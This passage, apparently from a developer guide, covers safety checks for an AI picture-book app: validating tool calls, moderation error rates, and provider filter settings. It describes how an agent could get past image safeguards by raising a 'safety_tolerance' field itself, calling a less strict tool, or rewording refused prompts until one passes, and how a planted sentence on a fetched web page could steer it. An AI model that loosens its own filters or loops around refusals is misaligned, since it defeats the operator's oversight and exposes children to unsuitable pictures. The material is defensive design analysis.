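    return "<img src='" + path + "'><p>" + args["caption"] + "</p>"
```

The flawed code works when the model behaves as expected, so a developer might not notice the problem in testing. The corrected version accepts fewer fields and sets more of the values itself.

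```python
FIELDS = {"page", "prompt", "style", "character", "caption"}
STYLES = {"watercolour": "soft watercolour",
          "pencil": "coloured pencil drawing"}

def generate_image(args, book):
    # Typed fields and length limits
    if set(args) != FIELDS:
        raise ValueError("missing or unknown field")
    if type(args["page"]) is not int or not 1 <= args["page"] <= 12:
        raise ValueError("page must be a whole number from 1 to 12")
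    for name, limit in (("prompt", 1000), ("caption", 300)):
        if type(args[name]) is not str or len(args[name]) > limit:
            raise ValueError(name + " must be text within the limit")

    # Permitted values: anything else causes an error
    style = STYLES[args["style"]]
    reference = book.portraits[args["character"]]

    # At most 20 pictures per book, including retries
    book.count_image(limit=20)

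    picture = service.create(
        prompt=escape_for_generator(args["prompt"]) + ", " + style,
        size="1024x1024", quality="medium", n=1,
        output_format="png", reference=reference)

    # The server chooses the file name and avoids the shell
    path = PICTURES / (secrets.token_hex(16) + ".png")
    path.write_bytes(picture)
    subprocess.run(["make-thumbnail", str(path)],
                   check=True, timeout=30)

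    # Encoding for a web page
    caption = html.escape(args["caption"])
    book.pages[args["page"]] = (
        f'<img src="/pictures/{path.name}"><p>{caption}</p>')
```

The model can no longer set the image size, the number of images, the file name or any web address. Because the handler rejects unknown fields, the model also can't add one that loosens the service's safety settings. The limit of 20 pictures leaves eight for retries. At the calculator's example price, it also caps the cost of a book's pictures at about 50 cents, before charges for text and reference images.

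The file name is 32 random characters, so books don't overwrite each other's pictures and a stranger can't guess the address of one. The server also writes the full path, so the value passed to a program won't start with a hyphen. Many programs treat a value that starts with a hyphen as an option, even if it arrives as a separate item in a list, so avoiding the shell doesn't prevent this problem.

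The function `escape_for_generator` has to match the syntax of the generator in use, and the developer must update it if that syntax changes. A real handler should also open the returned data to confirm that it is a PNG of the expected size. Rejected calls need their own limit, because an agent may keep trying different values and run up language model charges without producing a picture.

### Why these checks can be exact

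A book with twelve pages, two styles and four characters has 96 combinations of those fields, so a developer could test every one. But the prompt for page 5 is 150 characters long, and even with only lowercase letters and spaces, there are 27¹⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹⁴, possible texts of that length, which is too many to test.

Encoding works on free text because it doesn't depend on what the text means. `html.escape` replaces every angle bracket in the caption, whether the caption describes a fox or tries to run a script. An attacker can't get a bracket through by trying repeatedly, whereas repeated attempts at prompt injection may well succeed eventually.

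No similar rule can decide whether a picture suits a seven-year-old. "Fern lies still in the snow" could describe a nap or a death, and the text is identical in both cases.

Exact checks can still fail if the program doesn't apply them. ComfyUI had a rule that compared certain file names with a list of permitted values. But the program skipped that rule because its image-loading component defined its own validation step, as INCIBE's *CVE-2026-56673* (2026) describes. Developers can look for this kind of gap by sending a forbidden value through every route into the program, where even one acceptance reveals a bug.

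## How much do checks on prompts and on finished images catch?

Every moderation check makes mistakes, including checks on whether a picture suits a seven-year-old. Tests give a rough error rate, but the results depend heavily on who wrote the prompts and who judged the pictures.

### Classifiers and reasoning models

A text classifier is a model trained on examples that people have labelled to score text in several categories, such as violence or self-harm. The app or the image service blocks any text that scores above a threshold it sets. The classifier can check the prompt for page 5 before anyone pays for a picture, but it can't catch a problem that first appears in the picture.

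An image classifier scores the finished picture in the same way, so it can catch blood that no prompt mentioned. Some models check both text and images, including the free moderation model described in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), which has 13 categories.

A reasoning model can also act as a moderator. It receives a written policy along with the prompt or picture and reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. A developer can change the policy without training a new model. For the fox book, the policy might allow Fern to hunt for mice but forbid pictures of dead mice. OpenAI uses a reasoning model to check the inputs and outputs of its image tool.

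### Recall, false positives and precision

Suppose the picture-book app makes 1,000 pictures, of which 10 are unsuitable. A check gives these made-up results:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable pictures | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Suitable pictures | 20 | 970 | 990 |

The check's recall is 80%, because it caught 8 of the 10 unsuitable pictures. It also blocked 20 of the 990 suitable pictures, a false positive rate of about 2%. Its precision, the share of blocked pictures that were unsuitable, is only 8 out of 28, or about 29%, because suitable pictures are so much more common that even a 2% false positive rate produces most of the blocks.

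Lowering the threshold might catch a ninth unsuitable picture, but it would probably block more suitable ones too. Recall is of little use without a false positive rate, because a check that blocked every picture would have perfect recall.

### OpenAI's test of Images 2.0

For its April 2026 system card, OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 with prompts designed to produce pictures that broke its policies. It ran them in instant mode, the standard setting, and in thinking mode, which adds reasoning and tools. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. OpenAI then measured what percentage of the violating pictures each check would have caught, as shown in the table.

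| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the prompt check only | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both checks | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
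| Missed pictures as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

Thinking mode has more pictures because its first run produced so few violations that OpenAI ran the same prompts again. Several of the 58 missed pictures may therefore come from the same prompt.

The image check had higher recall in both modes, but the prompt check still helped considerably. In instant mode, the prompt check caught 60 of the 87 violating pictures that the image check missed. With the image check alone, 2.8% of all pictures would have been undetected violations, about three times the rate with both checks.

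### Why thinking mode has lower recall but a similar failure rate

Thinking mode missed one violating picture in eight, compared with about one in 25 for instant mode. But it also produced far fewer violating pictures to begin with. The share of all pictures that are undetected violations is the product of two rates:

share undetected = share violating × share of violating pictures missed

| Mode | Share violating | Share of those missed | Share undetected |
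|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 22.0% | 3.94% | 0.87% |
| Thinking | 6.7% | 12.5% | 0.84% |

OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe ones. As a result, many of the test prompts produced acceptable pictures. A parent who asked for something unsuitable might get a milder scene instead of an error message.

The lower recall probably has the same cause, although OpenAI does not say so. If the model makes the most obvious requests safe, the remaining violating pictures will tend to come from subtler requests, which are harder for the checks to recognize. The prompt check's recall fell much further than the image check's, which would make sense if more of the remaining prompts had innocent wording.

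Scaled down to 3,112 pictures, the thinking-mode results would include about 208 violating pictures, 477 fewer than in instant mode. About 26 of those would still get past both checks, only one fewer than in instant mode. In this test, thinking mode seems to have mostly prevented pictures that the checks would have caught anyway.

That can still benefit users, who get more pictures and fewer refusals. It also means a developer can't judge a system by recall alone, because a model that produces fewer violations can have lower recall and be just as safe.

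### Whether both checks miss the same pictures

Two checks help most when they make different mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, the share of violating pictures that both missed would be

(1 − recall of the prompt check) × (1 − recall of the image check)

| Mode | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Instant | 22.8% × 12.7% ≈ 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Thinking | 52.2% × 23.1% ≈ 12.0% | 12.5% |

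In instant mode, 27 pictures got past both checks, compared with about 20 expected if their mistakes were independent. In thinking mode, 58 got past both, compared with about 56 expected. The mistakes overlapped slightly more than expected, but the second check still provided most of the benefit of an independent one.

This is an average over all categories, so there could be types of picture that both checks nearly always miss. For example, both would probably allow a happy fox beside red mushrooms, because neither the prompt nor the picture breaks a general content policy. Multiplying the two checks' error rates would greatly underestimate the risk for that page.

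### Limits of the test

OpenAI wrote the prompts to cause violations, and it warns that the results don't show how often such prompts arise in normal use. Ordinary requests, such as a parent asking for a story about a fox cub, should have a failure rate much lower than 0.87%.

The grader's mistakes could instead make recall look better than it is. A violating picture that the grader labeled safe would not be among the 685, so it would not count as a miss even if both checks had allowed it. Judging each picture ten times reduces random mistakes but not consistent ones, so recall will still be overstated if the grader and the image check miss the same kinds of violation.

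OpenAI also tested its own product with its own prompts and policies, and nobody independent chose the test or confirmed the labels. The results could still be correct, and few outsiders could have measured each check separately.

### Risk over a twelve-page book

If each picture has the same independent chance p of being an undetected violation, the chance of at least one in n pictures is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

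| Number of pictures | Chance of at least one undetected violation at 0.87% each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87% |
| 12 | 9.9% |
| 24 | 18.9% |
| 100 | 58% |

With a failure rate below 1% per picture, a 12-page book has about a 10% chance of containing at least one missed picture. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 27 missed pictures. The 95% confidence interval for the rate per picture is about 0.6% to 1.3%, which gives a 7% to 14% chance for twelve pictures.

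Retries raise the risk slightly. If the checks removed the 658 violating pictures they caught in instant mode, users would see the remaining 2,454, of which 27 (1.1%) would be violating. If the app retried until every page had a picture, with the same odds each time, the chance of at least one violation in the book would be about 12%.

These figures are for a book in which all twelve prompts are attempts to get a violating picture. If only 1 in 100 prompts in ordinary books carried the same risk as OpenAI's test prompts, and the rest carried none, about 1 book in 1,000 would contain an undetected violation. An app that made 100,000 books a month would still release about 100 such books.

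Failures may also cluster in a few books, as they would if Fern's shared description were at fault.

### Results for Images 2.5

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 8, 2026) reports results by category for two new models, Flare and Sunburst. PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing* describes Flare as faster and Sunburst as more precise. OpenAI again used adversarial prompts and automated labels, but this time it sorted the results into safe pictures, blocked requests or pictures, and unsafe pictures that a user would have seen.

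| Category | Sunburst: safe | Sunburst: blocked | Sunburst: unsafe shown | Flare: unsafe shown | Images 2.0: unsafe shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
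| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
| Other, such as religious figures | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |

The same safety system can perform very differently across categories. Sunburst rarely produced a safe picture from a sexual prompt, but the checks blocked nearly all the rest. Of the sexual prompts that didn't end in a safe picture, only about 0.6% ended in an unsafe one that a user would have seen, compared with about 22% for wrongdoing. One possible reason is that a picture of someone breaking the law may contain nothing as recognizable as nudity.

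Both new models had a lower overall rate of unsafe pictures than Images 2.0, but no difference in that rate was statistically significant, overall or in any category. With the new models, more prompts led to a safe picture and fewer to a block, which was a clearer improvement.

Some of the category results are uncertain because the samples are small. The extremism percentages appear to come from a set of only 39 prompts, where one image would be 2.56% of the total. With so few prompts, even zero failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 7%.

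In April, undetected violations made up 0.87% of Images 2.0's pictures in instant mode and 0.84% in thinking mode. In the September test, the rate was 1.64%, which would mean an 18% chance of at least one violation in twelve pictures. OpenAI gives no reason for the increase, but harder prompts, a stricter grader or different settings could each explain it. The newer model, Sunburst, had a lower rate than Images 2.0 in the September test, which used the same prompts for both. Sunburst's rate of 1.09% would look worse if compared with the April results for Images 2.0.

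OpenAI released Images 2.6 on November 4, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for it that covers safety evaluations. The September results apply only to the models and safeguards that OpenAI tested then, so they may not hold for a developer who moves to 2.6. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), so even if only one in a million were an undetected violation, that would be 4,000 a week.

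### Tests by outside researchers

XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* tested image models on the T2ISafety benchmark. Google's Nano Banana Pro gave safe results 52% of the time, and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 did so 40% of the time. Both did poorly on violent and disturbing content. OpenAI reported that about 99% of its adversarial prompts ended safely, but it used different prompts and standards, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies' products.

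The two models also failed in different ways. Nano Banana Pro tended to alter a prompt to produce a milder picture. Seedream relied more on blocking, and when a prompt got past its filters, the picture was often highly toxic or disturbing. A failure rate counts a mildly unsuitable picture and a gory one as equal misses, although they are very different for a child.

*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) provides the most detailed outside evidence on image checks. The researchers turned off the external safety filters on five open image models and made pictures from both harmful prompts and ordinary news captions. Eight people rated a sample of 1,500 pictures, with at least four ratings for each. The researchers counted even mildly harmful pictures as harmful.

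They compared these ratings with those of three moderation systems: OpenAI's Moderation API, Amazon's Rekognition and Google's open model ShieldGemma. Each system flagged any picture it scored above 0.5. The table gives recall, then precision.

| Type of harm | OpenAI | Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 30.4% / 98.2% | 70.7% / 64.7% | 20.1% / 10.0% |
| Violence and gore | 68.6% / 93.4% | 63.4% / 93.7% | 37.2% / 59.3% |
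| Self-harm | 14.9% / 93.3% | 64.9% / 17.5% | 58.5% / 9.4% |
| Hate speech | 4.3% / 3.5% | 6.8% / 100% | 56.0% / 22.4% |
| Stereotypes | 8.2% / 5.2% | 0% / 0% | 31.7% / 9.9% |

The best recall for violence was 68.6%, so nearly a third of the violent pictures would have passed. OpenAI reported a much higher figure, 87.3%, for the image check in instant mode, but the two results are only loosely comparable because OpenAI's product uses a different, reasoning-based check and the tests used different pictures and definitions of harm.

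Some of the scores are low because the tools don't check images for every kind of harm. OpenAI's moderation model checks images only for sexual content, violence and self-harm. Its categories for hate, harassment, illicit advice and sexual content involving minors apply only to text. ShieldGemma also has no categories for hate speech or stereotypes, so the researchers used the highest score in any category for both systems. Developers who use these tools on finished images should check which categories apply to images, since a low score may only mean that the tool doesn't check for that kind of harm.

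People also find some categories harder to judge. Agreement among the raters, where 1 is perfect, was 0.85 for violence but only 0.62 for stereotypes and 0.61 for hate speech. All eight raters had a Greek cultural background, and other groups might have judged differently.

### When a different threshold would help

OpenAI's tool caught only 14.9% of the self-harm pictures, but it would score a randomly chosen harmful picture above a randomly chosen harmless one about 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the harmful pictures scored higher than the harmless ones but still fell below the 0.5 threshold, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them.

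The same was true of sexual content, where recall was 30.4% but the ranking was right 92% of the time. OpenAI's tool returns the scores as well as its own classification, so the picture-book app can use a stricter threshold for a child than for an adult.

No threshold would have produced good results for stereotypes, because all three systems were slightly worse than guessing at ranking harmful pictures above harmless ones. A lower threshold would have blocked harmless pictures at least as readily as harmful ones.

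Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that moderation systems do worse on generated pictures because their makers probably trained them mainly on real photographs. If so, a watercolour of a fox in a trap could be even harder to classify. The developer would need to choose thresholds using labelled pictures in the book's style.

### Open reasoning models as moderators

A developer can also run a moderator that follows the app's own policy. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives results for an open reasoning model made for this job. The scores combine precision and recall into one number, F1:

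F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Model | ToxicChat | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal safety reasoner | 81.3% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5 thinking | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 79.9% | 82.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.7% | 80.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 75.9% | 78.7% |

The smaller safeguard model did as well as the larger one, so a developer may not need the more expensive version. If its precision and recall were equal, a model with a score of 82.9% would miss about one harmful text in six. A cautious check with many false positives or a lenient one with many misses could get the same score.

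These are OpenAI's own results, and they concern text, so they don't show how well a reasoning model would judge a finished page. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, which can take a lot of time and computing power. For the fox book, the advantage of gpt-oss-safeguard is that the developer can write the policy, without needing someone to label a very large number of bedtime pages to train a classifier on the same standard.

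### How often checks block harmless pictures

Neither OpenAI card gives a false positive rate. In the April test, the grader found no violation in 2,427 of the instant-mode pictures, but OpenAI does not report how many of those the checks would have blocked. In the September card, a higher share of blocks counts as better, so a system that blocked everything would appear to do very well. Adversarial prompts are also the wrong material for measuring false positives, because a developer needs to know how often the checks block ordinary requests.

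Giakoumoglou and colleagues generated pictures from news captions. Human raters found violence in only 0.4% of the pictures they checked. The table shows how often two systems flagged these pictures as violent, for each image model.

| Moderation system | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Average over five image models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Rekognition | 1.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

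Rekognition flagged over four times as many pictures as the human ratings suggest it should have, so most of its flags were probably false positives. OpenAI's tool flagged far fewer pictures but caught slightly more of the ones that were actually violent. A tool that is better at detecting a category can therefore have higher recall without producing more false positives.

OpenAI's tool had a precision of 93.4% for violence in the main sample, meaning that 93.4% of the pictures it flagged as violent were violent, but about a third of all pictures in that sample were violent. The share in a children's app would be much lower. About four in five flags would be false if 1 picture in 1,000 were violent and the tool caught 68.6% of the violent pictures and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the rest.

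False positives also add up over a book. If pictures in a book triggered the checks as often as the news pictures did, and independently of one another, OpenAI's tool would flag at least one page in about 4% of 12-page books, compared with 19% for Rekognition. A book about a fox cub might trigger fewer flags than the news pictures, whose captions can describe protests and wars, though a story about a hunter could trigger more. The developer can measure the rate by running the check on pictures that parents have approved and counting how many it blocks.

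## What does the outside service check, and what is left to the application?

The picture-book app's image service does some moderation before the app adds any of its own. The amount depends on the service and on settings the developer may never have looked at.

### What three companies check by default

OpenAI's API has a "moderation" setting with two levels of filtering. According to OpenAI, the default, "auto", seeks to limit "certain categories of potentially age-inappropriate content", and "low" filters less. No value is stricter than the default, so the developer of a children's app can't use the setting to make the filter stricter.

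Google's default filter settings depend on which family of image models the app uses. For Imagen, Google's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* lists a medium filter as the default, with one stricter and one looser level. The Gemini models have adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists the company's current image models among those with adjustable filters. According to Google's *Safety settings*, these filters are off by default in Gemini 2.5 and later models because of "the model's inherent safety". Protections against the worst harms, such as content that endangers children, are always on.

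Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models, uses a scale called "safety_tolerance". According to its *Why is my prompt getting moderated?*, the scale runs from 0 (strictest) to 5 (least strict), and the default is 2.

| Service | Default | Stricter option | Looser option |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "auto" | None | "low" |
| Google Imagen | Medium | Yes | Yes |
| Google Gemini image models | Adjustable filters off | Three levels | None needed |
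| Black Forest Labs | 2 | 0 or 1 | 3 to 5 |

Google publishes a guide for developers moving from Imagen to the Gemini image models. A developer who switches without choosing safety settings goes from medium filtering to having the adjustable filters turned off. The newer model may need less filtering, so the images may be no worse, but test results from the old setup no longer apply.

The names of these settings can mislead. On Black Forest Labs' scale, a higher number means less protection, so a developer who reads "safety" and picks 5 to get more protection gets less. The scale also varies between companies that host the same models. Cloudflare lists values from 0 to 5, while Runware's *Black Forest Labs* lists 0 to 6.

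Google's "allow_adult" is a person-generation setting for Imagen that lets the model draw adults but not children. It is unrelated to adult content. Imagen 4 allows people of all ages by default, whereas most other Imagen models allow only adults. For a book in which every character is a fox, "dont_allow" is the best choice because it is the setting for leaving out people, such as the girl with the lantern whom the rewriter added to page 5. The Gemini image models have similar options, and if the developer doesn't choose one, whether people appear is left to the model, according to Google's *Vertex AI V1 API*.

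A threshold may also be based on something other than what a parent cares about. Google's standard Gemini filters act on the probability that content is unsafe, whatever its severity. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might have a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though many people would consider the second more severe. One version of the API also reports severity.

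Google offers developers two settings that stop the Gemini filters from blocking content. "BLOCK_NONE" still returns safety ratings, so the app can apply its own rules, while "OFF" removes the ratings too. Imagen can also return scores, but only if the developer requests them. Its categories include "Death, Harm & Tragedy", which is more relevant to a bedtime book than hate speech is.

Settings don't always have the effect a developer expects. In the forum post *Safety Filters not working for gemini-2.5-flash-image*, a developer complains that users made borderline explicit pictures despite strict thresholds. In *Vertex API image safety might be bugged*, another developer describes a harmless picture that Google's service kept blocking with the filters off. These are single complaints, and either developer may have made a mistake, but others can check for both problems with a few dozen test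 prompts.

### Running an open model without a service

A developer can also download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and run it on the app's own servers. No outside company then checks the prompt or the picture. Some open models come with a separate safety checker, but whoever runs the model can remove it.

The only remaining protection comes from what the model did or didn't learn in training. This protection is limited, since even the cleanest training data in Friedrich and colleagues' tests didn't prevent unsafe pictures. The developer would have to supply the prompt check, the image check, monitoring for abuse and the marks that identify a picture as AI-generated.

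A children's app benefits from self-hosting because the family's details never leave the app's servers and the model changes only when the developer changes it. The provider of a hosted model can withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Create image*, OpenAI retired DALL·E 3 on May 12, 2026, and shut down gpt-image-1 on October 23. Apps that used either model had to test a replacement.

### Why the model shouldn't control its own filter

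If a tool's definition includes a safety setting, the agent's model fills it in along with the prompt.

```json
{
  "prompt": {"type": "string"},
  "safety_tolerance": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 5}
}
```

A developer can give the model control of the safety filter without meaning to. Hosting companies publish machine-readable lists of the fields their services accept, and Cloudflare includes "safety_tolerance" in the same list as "prompt". If a developer turns the whole list into a tool definition, the model can change the filter setting. Some ready-made tools appear to allow this too. Playbooks' *FLUX Image Generator (Black Forest Lab) MCP server* advertises a tool server that offers "safety settings through natural language requests", and Glama lists safety tolerance among the parameters of another.

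Suppose the service blocks the picture for page 7, in which Fern finds the remains of the farmer's chicken. The agent's task is to finish the book, and it can read in the tool's description that 5 is the most permissive value. Changing 2 to 5 is an obvious next step, even without an attacker. An attacker could also request the change directly by planting a sentence on the fox page.

The developer should set the value in code that the model can't influence:

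```python
def generate_image(args):
    return service.create(prompt=args["prompt"], safety_tolerance=0)
```

In Google's guide for Gemini apps, the developer also chooses the safety settings when the program creates the model object, and the settings don't change while that object exists. Rejecting unknown fields, as the earlier tool handler does, adds a second layer of protection.

The same rule applies to the choice of service. An agent that can choose between two image tools can avoid the stricter filter by calling the other tool.

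### What the service doesn't know

An image service has customers who make medical diagrams, horror posters and bedtime books. A picture of a fox in a steel trap could legitimately illustrate an article about illegal hunting, so a service that blocked every such picture would fail a customer publishing that article. The service can't apply a standard suited to seven-year-olds to this app alone, because it doesn't know who will see the picture.

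OpenAI's reference for image requests lists fields for the size, format and moderation level, but none for the reader's age. The app can add "for a seven-year-old" to the prompt, which may produce a gentler picture but may also put a seven-year-old in it. The developer has no reason to assume that adding the phrase will make the service's filter stricter.

The service usually doesn't receive the rest of the story. It can approve a picture of a happy fox beside red mushrooms without access to the text that calls the mushrooms delicious, or approve three frozen-pond pictures separately when their sequence implies a drowning. An app can send more context through OpenAI's Responses API, which accepts earlier pictures and messages. OpenAI also analyses input pictures together with the prompt, but it describes this as a way to detect malicious edits, which is a different task from judging what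 a sequence of pages implies.

Finally, the service can't distinguish the sources of the text it receives, because the parent's request, the fox page and the model's own inventions all arrive in one prompt from one customer. OpenAI lets the app attach a "safety_identifier", a scrambled ID for each end user, to help OpenAI detect abuse. If a sentence planted on the fox page leads to a series of forbidden prompts, that ID will point to the parent. The app's own provenance records would at least list the fox page among the sources.

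### When the agent keeps rewording a refused prompt

When the service refuses a prompt, the agent receives the refusal as a tool result, which it reads before choosing its next action. To finish a page, the agent may reword the prompt and retry until a version passes. In this refusal loop, the refusals give the agent hints about how to get past the service's filter.

The services' own error messages can encourage the loop. Google's example of a safety error ends with "Please modify your input and retry." Black Forest Labs suggests making the prompt more specific or, if the content suits the app, raising the tolerance. OpenAI's sample code suggests removing abusive language or changing the prompt. This advice is reasonable for a person who can tell whether the request was innocent, but an agent may treat it as an instruction to continue.

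Repeated attempts weaken even a good filter. In OpenAI's April test, about 4% of violating pictures in instant mode got past both checks. If an agent made ten attempts at the same unsuitable picture, each with an independent 4% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 34%

After 20 attempts, it would be about 56%. Real attempts aren't independent, and some rewording makes the picture safer. But an agent can learn from each refusal, which could make later attempts more likely to succeed than this estimate assumes.

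A spending limit may not stop the loop, because Black Forest Labs doesn't charge for requests that it blocks. The app has to count attempts, including those that produce no picture. It should also count attempts across services, because a prompt that one service refuses could go to another, as happened by design in AI Dungeon.

OpenAI's published guidance is the most detailed of the three. OpenAI tells developers to wait and retry after a temporary server fault, but not to retry a blocked request automatically without changing the prompt or input images. The guidance doesn't cover whether an agent may write the new prompt, so the app needs its own rules. One workable set is below.

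| Result | What the app does |
|---|---|
| Rate limit or server fault | Waits, then sends the same request again |
| The service blocks the prompt or picture | Rechecks the story text, then allows one new scene |
| The service blocks the new scene too | Uses a plain background and flags the page for a person |
| Fewer pictures arrive than the app requested | Treats the missing ones as blocked |

If the agent replaces a blocked word with a milder synonym, the picture may stay the same, so the app could ask for a different scene instead. For page 7, that could be Fern looking back at the henhouse, with no chicken in view. The model that writes the new scene should work from the story and the app's picture policy, without seeing the refused prompt or the reason for the refusal. The new scene then goes through every check again.

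Replacing a blocked picture with a plain background leaves the story text unchanged, so the text needs to be checked again. If page 7 describes the dead chicken in detail, the child will still hear those words. A block can also be the first sign that the story went wrong several stages earlier. A block for sexual content in a book about a fox cub is a good reason to stop the whole book.

OpenAI's error can include whether the block came from the input or the output, and a broad category such as violence. OpenAI suggests using these details in developer logs and support work while keeping the main message to the user generic. Google also recommends a friendly message instead of a blank screen. For the parent, "We couldn't draw this page" and a button to choose another scene would be enough.

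The last row of the table comes from *API Issue*, a developer's complaint on OpenAI's forum that a request for several pictures can return fewer, with no reason given for the missing ones. One silent refusal could then put every later picture in the wrong place, as a missing scene can. Requesting one picture at a time avoids this.

### Usage policies and legal duties

Changing a filter doesn't change what a service's policy permits. Google reminds developers who use less restrictive settings that its Prohibited Use Policy still applies. Google's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* also puts some of the responsibility on developers, saying it is important that they understand and test the models so that they can deploy them safely.

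The application also has legal duties that no outside service can fully take over. In the EU, new prohibitions on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material apply from December 2, 2026. A book about foxes is unlikely to contain either. The risk changes if the app lets parents upload a photograph so that their child can appear in the story, because the app then edits pictures of real children. Both the uploaded photograph and the edited image would need stricter checks than the rest of the book.

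The EU's AI Act also requires providers of systems that generate images or text to mark the output in a form that software can detect. This duty took effect in August 2026, with extra time for some existing systems. A company that sells a picture-book app under its own name may count as a provider even if another company made the models, so it should get legal advice on its role.

OpenAI's pictures already carry C2PA metadata, a record of the picture's origin stored in the file, and SynthID, an invisible watermark in the picture itself. The app can accidentally remove the metadata when it makes a thumbnail or a printable PDF, so the developer should test the finished book as well as the original file. These marks don't cover the story text.

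In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, it has also required covered platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. This duty mainly applies to services that host users' material. An app that only sends a private book to one family may not be covered, but an app with a public gallery of family books could be. Its developer would then need a way to receive requests and find every copy of a picture, including cached thumbnails.

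### Grok and the limits of fixing one product

The controversy over Grok shows the risk of putting a generator with loose limits into a widely used product. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in revealing clothing or sexual poses. Grok complied with many of these requests and posted the results publicly.

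On January 9, X began allowing only paying subscribers to use Grok's image tools in public replies, but people could still use similar tools in the separate Grok app. Days later, X announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

The UK regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on January 12, and the European Commission opened one on January 26. The Commission is examining, among other things, whether X properly assessed the risks before it deployed Grok's features. Both regulators are investigating the platform that offered the tool to the public, though opening an investigation is not a finding that the company broke the law.

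X and xAI belonged to the same corporate group, so they could change the generator as well as the product. The developer of a picture-book app usually can't change the generator, so if the image service has loose limits, the developer has to block unsuitable requests and pictures in the app or switch to another service.

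## Where should each check sit?

The picture-book app can run checks at seven points between the parent's request and the finished book. The early checks cost little but can only cover text. The app can check a picture only after paying to generate it, and by then a planted instruction may already have caused harm.

| Position | Information available | Can catch | Can't catch | Cost | On failure |
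|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and fetched material | The parent's words, the child's age, the fox page | Forbidden requests, obvious planted instructions | Anything the models add later | One text check per source | Block the request, or drop the web page and use another |
| Story | The request and all twelve passages | Drift, frightening or dangerous text | What the pictures will show | One text check | Repair the passage |
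| Storyboard record | The story and all twelve scenes | Missing scenes, lost context, sequences that imply harm | Changes by the service's rewriter, drawing mistakes | Ordinary code and one text check | Repair the scene |
| Tool call | The exact arguments and their sources | Bad paths, sizes and addresses, private data, unplanned calls | Harm that depends on other pages | Almost nothing for code, about a second for a model | Block the call |
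| Each returned image | The picture, its prompt and the page's text | Blood, nudity, people nobody asked for | Harm that depends on other pages | One image check per page, after paying for the picture | Repair once, then use a plain background |
| Assembled book | All words and pictures in reading order | Harmful combinations, pictures on the wrong page | Damage that a tool call has already done | One long check of text and images | Repair the page, then ask a person |
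| Before publishing, storing or feeding back | The finished files, their sources and their destination | Scripts, private data in a public gallery, untrusted text entering the agent's memory | Subtle problems that earlier checks missed | Mostly ordinary code | Block, and ask a person about public books |

Storage needs a check because a saved character profile, like a saved memory, can carry a planted sentence into later books. Error messages and finished pictures that go back to the agent also need a check.

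When a request fails a check, the system can sometimes repair it instead of blocking it. *Agentic Moderation* (2025), a design for models that take both text and images, blocks some requests, reframes others in a safer form and forwards the rest. A separate evaluator then checks the response. In the fox book, blocking makes sense when harm could reach beyond the app, as with private data in a prompt. Repair suits most unsuitable scenes, because a small change, such as having Fern hide behind a different tree, matters little to the parent.

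Asking for human review only helps if someone is there to do it. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested AI judges that could allow, warn about or block an agent's action, or ask for human review. One judge missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if a request for review counted as a catch, but 9.8% if it didn't.

### Three rival arrangements

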